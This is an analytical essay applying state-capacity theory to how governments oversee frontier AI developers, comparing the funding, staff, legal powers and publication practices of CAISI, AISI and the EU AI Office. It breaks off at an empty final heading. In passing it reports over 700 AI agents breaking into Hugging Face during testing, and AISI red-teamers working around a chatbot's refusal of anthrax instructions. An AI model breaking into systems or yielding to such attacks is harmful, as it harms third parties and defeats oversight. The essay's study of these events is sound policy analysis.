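# State capacity and the regulation of frontier AI

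## What is state capacity, and what would it mean to have it over frontier AI?

State capacity is a state's ability to make its policies produce the outcomes it intends. Social scientists use the idea to explain why one government collects the taxes it levies and keeps order in the territory it claims, while another with much the same laws does neither. Most of their research concerns taxation, war, public services and economic growth. In the 2020s, governments also began trying to oversee the few companies that build the most capable AI models, which raises the question of what a government needs for its orders to those companies to work.

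### Giving orders and carrying them out

The usual starting point is the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which separates two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrated the difference with Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who can have anyone in front of her beheaded at a word but has little power over people she can't see. Roman and Chinese emperors had this kind of power. A modern democracy has much less despotic power, since its politicians answer to voters, financiers and the law, but it can tax wages at source, retrieve records on nearly everyone and enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere inside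 its borders.

Because the two powers vary independently, Mann derived four types of state from them.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
| High despotic power | Imperial | Authoritarian |

He placed the capitalist democracies close to the bureaucratic type because they carry out decisions well while groups outside the state largely control what is decided. He added that such states are strong against individuals and weak groups but, by historical standards, feeble against dominant ones. A leading AI company is far more like a dominant group than a single taxpayer, so a state's success in collecting payroll tax is poor evidence of its power over that company.

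Mann listed several techniques that infrastructural power rests on, including a central division of labour, literacy, standard weights and measures, and fast communications. These techniques spread through society rather than belonging to the state alone, and private groups may master a new one before officials do, a head start that companies have had with AI.

Theda Skocpol (1985), another sociologist, divided the idea further in *Bringing the State Back In*, writing of state capacities in the plural. All of them depend on stable control of the territory, loyal and skilled officials, and plenty of money. Beyond those foundations, she argued, one of the most important facts about a state's power may be its unevenness across policy areas. A state can build an efficient transport network and still fail to change the structure of its medical system. Her example, from work with Kenneth Finegold,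 was the US Department of Agriculture after the First World War, which they called "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness". The federal government was fragmented and open to outside interests, yet the department had the experts, plans and practical experience to design the New Deal's farm programmes. A government's control over AI developers may therefore be stronger or weaker than its general reputation for competence suggests.

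### Policy, outcome and the link between them

Mann and Skocpol leave some doubt about what an observer should look for. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, offer a stricter definition. They begin with the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Here A is the state and B is the members of society, and the state adopts a policy, *p*, to bring about an outcome, *y*. State capacity is the strength of the causal link from *p* to *y*. If two governments adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to succeed.

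Because of the words "would not otherwise do", judging capacity requires comparing what happened under the policy with what would have happened without it. Outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count. The link between policy and outcome is also probabilistic, so a single failure does not prove incapacity. And *y* has to be something the rulers wanted, admirable or not, which excludes accidental side effects.

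A government has three kinds of instrument for moving people towards *y*: coercion, incentives and persuasion (Lindvall and Teorell use the borrowed phrase sticks, carrots and sermons). Lindvall and Teorell express each one as a condition on what a citizen prefers. If *y* is paying a tax, for example, u(y) is the value to the citizen of paying it and u(not-y) is the value of evading it.

- Coercion works if u(y) > u(not-y) − u(punishment), where the last term is the cost of the punishment to the citizen.
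- Incentives work if u(y) + u(reward) > u(not-y).
- Persuasion works by altering the preferences themselves, from u to a new u*, so that u*(y) > u*(not-y).

Lindvall and Teorell consider revenue, human capital (the quality of the administration) and information the three most important resources that a state uses to make an instrument effective. A tax authority that threatens evaders needs money to pay inspectors, inspectors who can follow a set of accounts, and a register that shows who has paid. The mix depends on the instrument. Coercion fails where officials cannot tell who has complied. Incentives take more money but, if they are well designed, less monitoring of individual cases. Persuasion needs no record of who complied, but it does need a way to reach people and some idea of how they think. On Lindvall and Teorell's account, researchers can measure the resources but never the causal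 link itself, and a state cannot make up for a lack of one resource with more of another.

This is why Lindvall and Teorell object to the most familiar way of dividing state capacity, into coercive, extractive and administrative parts. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, build a general-purpose measure on that division because they regard the three parts as the minimum a modern state needs and as the ones most plausibly distinct from each other. Lindvall and Teorell call the division a category mistake because its parts are different kinds of thing. Coercion is an instrument the state uses on people, administrative capacity is a resource that makes instruments work better, and extraction is a way of getting more resources.

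Hanson and Sigman reply, fairly, that the three are closely linked in practice. Collecting tax takes trustworthy officials, records and enforcement, so states that are good at one tend to be good at the others. That may be enough for ranking whole countries over half a century, but not for finding out why a particular order failed, because the remedy for a missing instrument (a new law, perhaps) differs from the remedy for a missing resource.

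### Four dimensions of capacity

Four dimensions from this literature bear most directly on the regulation of an industry.

Fiscal capacity, which Hanson and Sigman call extractive capacity, is the ability to raise revenue. Margaret Levi, in her work on rulers and taxation, linked it to everything else a state does, because a state with more revenue can extend its rule further.

Administrative capacity is the skill, organisation and professionalism of the state's officials. The idea goes back to Max Weber's account of professional bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman include regulating commercial activity, along with the technical competence and record-keeping this requires.

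Legal capacity is the ability to make binding rules and enforce them. The term comes from the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, who used it more narrowly to mean a state's ability to enforce contracts and property rights. They paired it with fiscal capacity and, according to Hanson and Sigman, argued that investing in one gives a state more reason to invest in the other. A regulator needs legal capacity in the broader sense because it imposes duties that a company owes to the public as well as to its business partners.

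Information capacity is a state's ability to collect and process reliable information about what it governs. The concept derives mainly from James Scott's idea of legibility, the extent to which a society is arranged so that officials can read and record it. Thomas Brambor and colleagues, and separately Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, later developed measures based on these ideas.

Fiscal, administrative and information capacity closely match Lindvall and Teorell's three resources, but legal capacity does not. A power to demand documents is nearer to an instrument, so by their standard this list mixes categories too. It still includes legal capacity because the public bodies that oversee AI differ most visibly in what the law lets them do. It leaves out coercive capacity in the military sense because nobody doubts that the British police could enter an office in London.

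### Autonomy, legitimacy and the choice to act

State capacity is easy to confuse with state autonomy and bureaucratic autonomy. In Lindvall and Teorell's account, capacity is how far the state gets its way with society, while state autonomy is how far it is free of outside control, including control by the firms it regulates. A state that faithfully and efficiently carries out a policy written by an industry has high capacity but little autonomy. Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's freedom from elected politicians. Lindvall and Teorell deliberately leave it aside by treating the bureaucracy as a resource of the state. That simplification fits AI poorly, because small expert bodies inside larger departments do much of the oversight.

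Legitimacy is an internal motivation to obey. In the notation above, it is part of the shape of u before the government has threatened or offered anything, so a legitimate government needs fewer threats or incentives to get compliance. Levi described a mixed case, quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people obey as long as they believe that most others are doing their part. OpenAI described its own position in similar terms in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). It complained that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories work to comparable standards, and that its pause in training that September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting itself as careful, but if the complaint is sincere, a state might gain much compliance just by assuring each developer that the others are under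 the same rule.

Hanson and Sigman warn that judging capacity by its effects confuses a state that cannot do something with one that has chosen not to. Francis Fukuyama, whom they cite, distinguishes the scope of a state's activities from its strength within that scope, and describes the United States as limited in scope but very strong within it. This distinction fits American AI policy well. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a White House task force set up in autumn 2026 would, under its reported charter, examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Because the government is still considering this requirement, the lack of enforcement does not show that it lacks the capacity to enforce it.

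### The developers and their overseers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A company can stop being a frontier developer if its models don't improve as the technology advances.

Three public bodies do much of the overseeing in the West:

- CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
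- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a research directorate of the British science and technology department that tests the most powerful models before their release.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute until the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion. By November 2026 it had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title, probably because a presidential order of 29 September had adopted that term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* lists its tasks, none of which includes compelling a company to hand anything over. One task is to guard American technology against burdensome regulation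 by foreign governments. Since capacity concerns intended outcomes, CAISI should not be judged on how tightly it restrains developers, because its government has not set that goal.

AISI cannot compel anyone either. It depends on the companies' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, though they also credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The AI Office, by contrast, has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European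 Union is not a state in the ordinary sense, but Mann, in defining a state, stresses central institutions that make binding rules for a territory and sets aside the part about physical force. For AI regulation, the Union comes close enough to this definition for the concept to apply.

### One order, followed through

Suppose a state orders that no developer may release a model until somebody has tested its ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. The order is *p*. The outcome *y* is harder to state, because the order requires only that the model be tested, not that it pass. A developer could get an alarming result and still release the model legally under the order. If the state wants dangerous models kept off the market until they have adequate safeguards, it also needs a rule about what must happen after each result. With or without that rule, the order would not cover harm that occurs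 before release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) recalls a case in which more than 700 autonomous agents, produced by two OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while the models were still being tested.

Dahl's "otherwise" also applies to the order. AISI already tests leading models with their developers' consent, and would do so without the order. The order therefore shows capacity only over a developer that would have skipped the test, cut it short or released the model before the result came in. To change what that developer does, the state needs at least the following.

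1. A rule with clear edges. Officials have to settle which models the order covers, what counts as release and how much cyber ability counts as dangerous. This is harder than it sounds: Martino Lena argues that even the meaning of "frontier" still comes partly from the providers' own criteria.

2. Advance knowledge. The state must know that a model exists and when its developer plans to release it. European experience with incident reports is not encouraging. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November 2026 that the reports reaching Brussels did not add up to an overall picture and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

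3. Access to the right version of the model, whether by legal power or by consent. In late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI answered that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public one carried stricter safeguards. A state would want to test both. The unguarded model shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, and the guarded one shows what a customer can get.

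4. A test that still measures something. AISI's specialists had expected to use their most advanced cyber test for several months. The same model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The institute did detect a large jump in ability, which is what the test was for. But a model that completes the hardest task available has shown only the least it can do, so the next model will need a harder test.

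5. People and computers to run the test in time. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, a figure from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Whether that is too few depends on how many models arrive each year and how much of the work outside experts can do. In Britain the government promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* records.

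6. Somebody competent to decide what the result means. When to stop testing, and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, are partly matters of judgement, as Martino Lena stresses. OpenAI concedes as much about the capability thresholds that it would like the whole industry to adopt. If officials cannot make the judgement, the developer will make it for them.

7. A reason for the developer to obey.

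The last item requires the state to use its instruments, and a rough calculation shows how coercion depends on information. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Imagine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that would lose €200 million in sales by waiting for the test. The largest fine it faces is €600 million, three times the cost of waiting. Lindvall and Teorell's condition for coercion would be easy to meet if the fine were certain, but the company will discount it by the chance of escaping it. Outsiders can see that a model has been released, but it is much harder for them to establish whether it was properly tested first. If *q* is the probability that the state finds out and imposes the full fine, the threat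 works only when *q* × 600 is greater than 200, so *q* must be above one third. If the state would catch one untested release in four, the expected fine is €150 million, and the developer does better to release without the test. The threat of exclusion from the market, or of damage to the company's reputation, would lower the required probability, but coercion would still depend on detection.

Britain has no comparable means of coercion to use on AISI's behalf, so it relies on persuasion and incentives. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from December 2026, the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and work with AISI, and offered them the institute's expertise in evaluating their models. Under Lindvall and Teorell's definition, this still counts as state capacity if any developer tests more than it would have done unasked. Getting developers to cooperate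 becomes harder when a rival is about to launch, because they gain more from releasing early. The British government can then improve its offer or argue harder, but the developer can still decline.

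## Is money what the overseers lack?

The United States and Britain can raise far more money than AI oversight costs. It is harder to get a legislature to spend that money on oversight and to get around the pay rules that limit what it buys. Low spending is still an obvious explanation for weak oversight outside Britain, since AISI can offer developers its expertise only because the British government pays for it. Political scientists have reason to take this explanation seriously, because many of them treat the ability to raise money as the core of state capacity.

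### Taxation as a stand-in for capacity

Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed, argued that states make war, suppress rivals at home, protect their supporters and extract resources, and that extraction supplies the means for the other three. Rulers who wanted to fight needed regular income, so they built tax offices. Researchers have not found the same link between war and taxation in South America or Africa. But Levi's more general point, that revenue lets a state extend its rule, doesn't depend on war.

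The share of national income that a state collects in tax is also evidence of how well its records, officials and courts work. A state can collect tariffs by posting customs officers at its ports. To collect income tax, it has to find out who earns what, usually from employers and banks, and pursue those who don't pay. Besley and Persson observe that rich countries collect much more than poor ones even where their legal tax rates are similar, which suggests that much of the difference comes from enforcement.

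This inference is little help with AI. A tax office does not learn how to test a model for skill at cyberattacks by receiving wage records from every employer. The sums involved are also so small that the ability to raise them doesn't matter. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, or nearly $10 million a minute, which is roughly CAISI's annual funding.

### What the overseers get

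Published figures for CAISI's current budget range from $10 million to $15 million because they count different things. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the congressional statement on the 2026 spending law, which reserved at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and allowed "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money to go through CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years. In its budget request for 2027, NIST gives the existing base as $11 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, reaches $15 million by spreading a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years and adding half of it to the budget. It concedes that the loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's present work.

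Larger figures are proposals or estimates of need. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

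| Amount | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Upper limit of CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| $11 million | Base for the 2027 request | NIST |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan | IFP |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 | NIST |
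| $26 million or $84 million a year | Estimated need for a limited or a fully equipped centre | IFP |
| About $100 million a year | Obernolte's estimate of need | FedScoop |

The bill would thus authorise less than the administration has requested. CAISI had received neither sum by November 2026, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still put its allocation at $10 million. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A new Congress will make later decisions, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will control both chambers.

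An opinion column in Mint puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, which fits the Associated Press estimate that CAISI has about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The column also says the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, which is more than three and a half times the annual budget and so presumably covers several years. In October 2026, the government promised a further £120 million.

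The AI Office's budget is harder to isolate because the office belongs to a larger Commission department, but its 36-person evaluation unit gives some idea of the scale. IFP assumes that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate the unit would cost $12.6 million a year, more than CAISI's whole appropriation, though Brussels salaries and overheads will differ.

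### What the ratios show

Both governments could afford to spend far more on these institutes. CAISI receives about one dollar in every 500,000 that the federal government collects, and even Obernolte's $100 million would equal about ten minutes of federal revenue. AISI gets about one pound in every 13,000 of the roughly £860 billion that the British tax authority collects each year, nearly forty times CAISI's share.

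American budgets for other AI projects also show that the shortage is a matter of choice. The administration's defence plans for 2027 include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill summarised in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the Commerce Department's export-control bureau $414.2 million. But CAISI's parent, NIST, faces cuts. Excluding projects added by individual members of Congress, NIST requested about $115 million less for its research account than it received in 2026, while asking to more than double CAISI. The House bill would cut the account by $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI's expansion therefore has to compete for funds with laboratories facing cuts.

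A low share of revenue doesn't show how much oversight should cost. Testing a model takes about the same work in a small country as in a large one, so there is little reason for the budget to grow with the economy. IFP's figure of $850 million a year, which is what the United States would spend if it matched Britain's share of government spending, is therefore a poor guide to need. It also looks too high. If Britain's share is AISI's £66 million out of around £1.3 trillion in public spending, the same share of $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $350 million.

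IFP's estimates of $26 million and $84 million are more useful because they start from the tasks the government has given CAISI. The smaller sum would pay for basic tests of new models, baseline standards, and limited work with industry and foreign partners. The larger would let CAISI test more models more often and study foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies. IFP based its costs partly on conversations with members of evaluation organisations, who may be inclined to value evaluation highly. Still, the administration's request is close to the lower estimate, and IFP points out that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

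Comparisons with industry give larger ratios. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, some 700 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

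These ratios exaggerate the overseers' disadvantage, because most of a developer's computing goes to building models and serving customers, and a tester does neither. AISI's most advanced cyber test used about $50 worth of computing. Computing would take only about $6 million of IFP's $84 million budget. Industry's wealth matters more when the two sides want to hire the same people.

### What the money can buy

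Testing depends mainly on skilled staff, so more money should add capacity fairly directly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", which would let them serve for a few years without giving up their industry careers.

In its 2027 request, NIST asks for 34 new posts at CAISI and lists salaries of $143,913 to $169,279 for the scientists and engineers. The new salaries, excluding three junior support posts, total about $4.7 million for a full year. Doubling them would cost another $4.7 million, less than a third of the $16 million increase NIST is requesting. Congress could easily afford this, but the ordinary federal pay scale doesn't allow it. IFP puts the top of that scale in Washington at $195,200 and argues that senior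 researchers and team leaders need more. Some special hiring powers already permit higher pay.

The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department appoint up to 15 experts outside the usual pay system, at no more than the Vice President's salary, which is a little under $300,000. Fifteen such salaries would total less than $4.5 million a year, under a quarter of the $20 million the bill authorises. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew that too, according to Roll Call. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million and left the limit in place, CAISI could hire many more people on ordinary terms but still only 15 experts under the special pay rule.

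The government could still afford much higher pay. If every employee in IFP's fully equipped centre cost $1 million a year instead of $350,000, and every other cost rose in proportion, the total would rise from $84 million to $240 million, which is about 25 minutes of federal revenue.

Money doesn't guarantee results, either. NIST forecast that the extra $16 million would let CAISI publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029. But the Associated Press found that by August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. Its allocation had not fallen, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the halt.

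### Charging the industry

A government that struggles to get its legislature to fund a regulator can charge the industry instead. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. In return, the FDA agrees to target dates for its reviews, which it negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the law every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills applicants by the hour for its staff's time and charges companies an annual fee for each operating reactor.

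The drug fees did make reviews faster. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and colleagues credited them with much of the fall in approval times, and found no significant rise in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter's team was right, the deadlines attached to industry money are more dangerous than the money itself. Hourly billing carries a different risk, because a slow review costs the applicant more and costs the commission nothing.

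Both kinds of fee work because a company can't sell the drug or run the reactor without approval. Testing at CAISI is voluntary, and H.R. 9363 would keep it that way. If CAISI charged for a test, it would be charging developers for cooperating, which in Lindvall and Teorell's notation would lower u(y), the value to the developer of doing what the government wants. For a fee to work, the government would have to either make testing compulsory first or charge every frontier developer, whether or not it submitted a model.

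The European Union already charges very large online platforms an annual supervision fee under its Digital Services Act of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A fee based on net income would raise nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss. A fee of 0.05% of sales would raise €10 million a year from a developer with sales of €20 billion. Early versions of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body charge developers fees.

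If CAISI charged fees, it would need permission from Congress to keep them, because federal agencies must normally hand the money they receive to the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) contains an explicit exception of this kind to let the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees, more than CAISI's whole appropriation.

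OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to the Associated Press, although that is not the same as offering to pay a levy. IFP suggests a non-profit NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropies could voluntarily support training schemes and joint projects. This would not require compulsory testing, but it would leave CAISI more exposed to pressure from donors, because a company that disliked a test result could stop giving, whereas it would still owe a statutory fee.

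## Can one expert agency do the job?

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026 because the administration told it to. Officials wanted no public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's specialists kept testing models, but their findings no longer reached anyone outside the government. Research on bureaucracy examines both what makes officials good at their work and what makes other people act on it.

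### Recruitment and careers

Max Weber described the modern official in *Economy and Society* (1922). The state selects officials for technical qualifications, usually shown by an examination or a diploma, pays them a fixed salary and promotes them through a hierarchy by seniority, achievement or both. They follow written rules and cannot sell or inherit their posts. Officials who expect to spend their working lives in such a service have good reason to learn the job thoroughly and to avoid anything that might end their careers.

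Peter Evans and James Rauch tested this idea in *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999). They asked experts on 35 developing countries about the main economic agencies between 1970 and 1990, including how many senior officials had entered by examination, how long officials usually stayed and how their pay compared with private salaries. They combined ten of the answers into a "Weberianness" score for each country. Countries with higher scores grew significantly faster, even after Evans and Rauch controlled for initial income and schooling.

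The questions were about facts such as exams and tenure, which limited the temptation to flatter successful countries. But the experts answered in the 1990s, when they already knew which economies had grown. Several of the high scorers were East Asian, and 35 cases are too few to rule out other things those countries had in common as explanations.

In a second study of the same countries, published in 2000, Rauch and Evans compared each part of the score with ratings of how well the bureaucracies performed. Recruitment on merit mattered most, followed by internal promotion and stable careers. They could not establish a clear effect for competitive salaries. That is mildly encouraging for governments that can't match what AI companies pay, although the pay gap at a developing country's finance ministry in 1980 was far smaller than the one between a government scientist and a researcher at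 OpenAI.

AI testing bodies recruit on merit but offer little of the long-term career in Weber's model of bureaucracy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and Kratsios wants specialists to come to CAISI for tours of duty. This makes sense because most people learn how frontier models work by building them at a company, and what they know goes out of date within a few years. But short stays leave these bodies with less knowledge of government itself, such as which official can hold up a decision and what evidence a minister needs. AISI has partly made up for this by hiring people with government experience as well as technical specialists. Its chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, spent the previous decade in various government departments, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

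### How agencies earn room to act

Daniel Carpenter, whose team studied the FDA's deadlines, had earlier asked why some American agencies got their way with Congress and others didn't. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he compared the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Interior Department between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians let it follow a course they would not have chosen. They give way because stopping the agency would hurt them more.

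Carpenter found three conditions for this. The agency's leaders must want something different from what politicians and organised interests want. The agency must be able to do things that no other body can do as well. And it must have a reputation for that ability among many separate groups, so that no single patron can shut it down. The Post Office met all three conditions. It had built support among farmers, newspapers, moral reformers and business, and used it to win free rural delivery and a postal savings bank. The Interior Department had much the same formal status but never acquired such a reputation, and it achieved far less.

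On this account an agency earns its autonomy in public, so CAISI's loss of its reports is more serious than it looks. Those reports were the main way for Congress, other scientists and foreign governments to learn that the centre was good at its job. Its best-known defenders in 2026 were AI companies, above all OpenAI. They are useful allies, but they are also the firms CAISI tests, and they are a much narrower group than the Post Office's supporters.

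In *What Is Governance?* (2013), Francis Fukuyama measures an agency's autonomy by the orders politicians give it. An agency has little autonomy if its orders are numerous, detailed or contradictory, and a lot if they are few and general. He argues that the quality of government first rises with autonomy and then falls. With too little autonomy, officials can't do anything sensible because politicians direct every step. With too much, they choose their own goals, as the Japanese army did in the 1930s. The best level lies somewhere between, and is higher when officials are more capable. Corrupt or untrained officials need tight rules because they will misuse discretion, while highly skilled ones should have more freedom because detailed rules would stop them using what they know.

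By this reasoning, CAISI's specialists should have plenty of freedom. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, they include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, and observers widely regard them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Fukuyama's argument concerns the whole organisation's capacity, and a small group of excellent researchers may have no experience of running a secure programme or handling classified material. Their skill at testing is a good reason to let them choose and design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a model is released.

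### Pockets of effectiveness

Researchers on developing countries call public agencies that do their jobs well when most of the state does not "pockets of effectiveness". Michael Roll's collection *The Politics of Public Sector Performance* (2014) includes Nigeria's food and drug regulator as an example. Dora Akunyili took over the agency in 2001. Under her, and with the president's support, it dismissed corrupt staff, raided markets that sold counterfeit medicines and published its results. She survived an assassination attempt in 2003.

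Two explanations dominate this research. Erin McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) focuses mainly on conditions inside the agencies. In Ghana, she found that competent, committed officials did best in small groups where they saw each other daily, because their way of working became normal there and they could shield it from the rest of the administration. Sam Hickey and colleagues (2023) focus on political leaders. They followed finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, and found that performance rose and fell with the leaders' need for it. A president who depended on foreign lenders protected the officials who dealt with those lenders, but the officials lost much of that protection when the need passed.

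Britain and the United States are strong states by any usual standard, but neither government had many people who could test a frontier model when it set up its AI institute. In this field, the institutes were islands much like the ones McDonnell studied. AISI had to build its own culture around work that few civil servants have ever done. In May 2026, four of its experts spent a Tuesday trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and used a custom algorithm when it refused, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

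In a strong state, the administration around a pocket of effectiveness is less likely to corrupt it or leave its staff unpaid than in a weak state, but more likely to contain other capable bodies that want the same work. Once AI models became good at cyberattacks, CAISI had to compete with security officials who had more influence with the president. Hickey's finding doesn't fit this case neatly, because the rulers' interest in AI testing increased in 2026 and CAISI's position still got worse.

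### AISI, CAISI and the AI Office compared

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Technical seniority | Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford | A former OpenAI alignment lead heads safety work | Specialists, with an outside scientific panel |
| Hiring | From AI companies, universities and other departments | Mostly ordinary federal posts | Largely fixed-term contracts for EU citizens |
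| Leadership | Founding director promoted in 2025; interim successor left in August 2026 | One director removed and another resigned in 2026; acting head since July | Led at its start by a career Commission official |
| Publication | Publishes test results | None since June 2026 | Confidentiality rules in the AI Act |
| Influence | Access to the Prime Minister and the cyber agency | Little visible effect on major decisions | Part of the body that takes binding decisions |

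The leadership of the AI Security Institute (AISI) has been less stable than its reputation suggests. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, as UKTN reported, while Henry de Zoete, a technology founder who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, joined the leadership. By then the government had also scrapped the department that founded the institute. One AISI recruitment page lists Yarin Gal as a former research director and Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist, though another AISI page still lists Irving as chief scientist.

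These departures did AISI little harm, and some may have helped. Ilott left for a promotion to interim director general for AI in the parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, so the institute's founding director became a senior official above it. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August 2025. AISI therefore has people present when ministers make decisions, and Beaumont's return may give it another ally at GCHQ.

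It can also publish its findings. Its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the work, the technology secretary told reporters (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Publishing carries some risk because the agency tests models only with their developers' consent. So far the companies have kept cooperating, even when they disputed how representative a result was, as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

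The EU's AI Office sits inside a department of the European Commission, and its specialists support the Commission's decisions. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, was already a senior Commission official when the office opened in 2024. The AI Act requires national regulators to use their powers independently and without bias, but it gives supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. This gives outside experts a legal route to officials who can act, which neither AISI's nor CAISI's staff have. The office has yet to show how it responds to an alarming result, and by late 2026 it had not built up a public record of evaluations like AISI's.

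### CAISI in 2026

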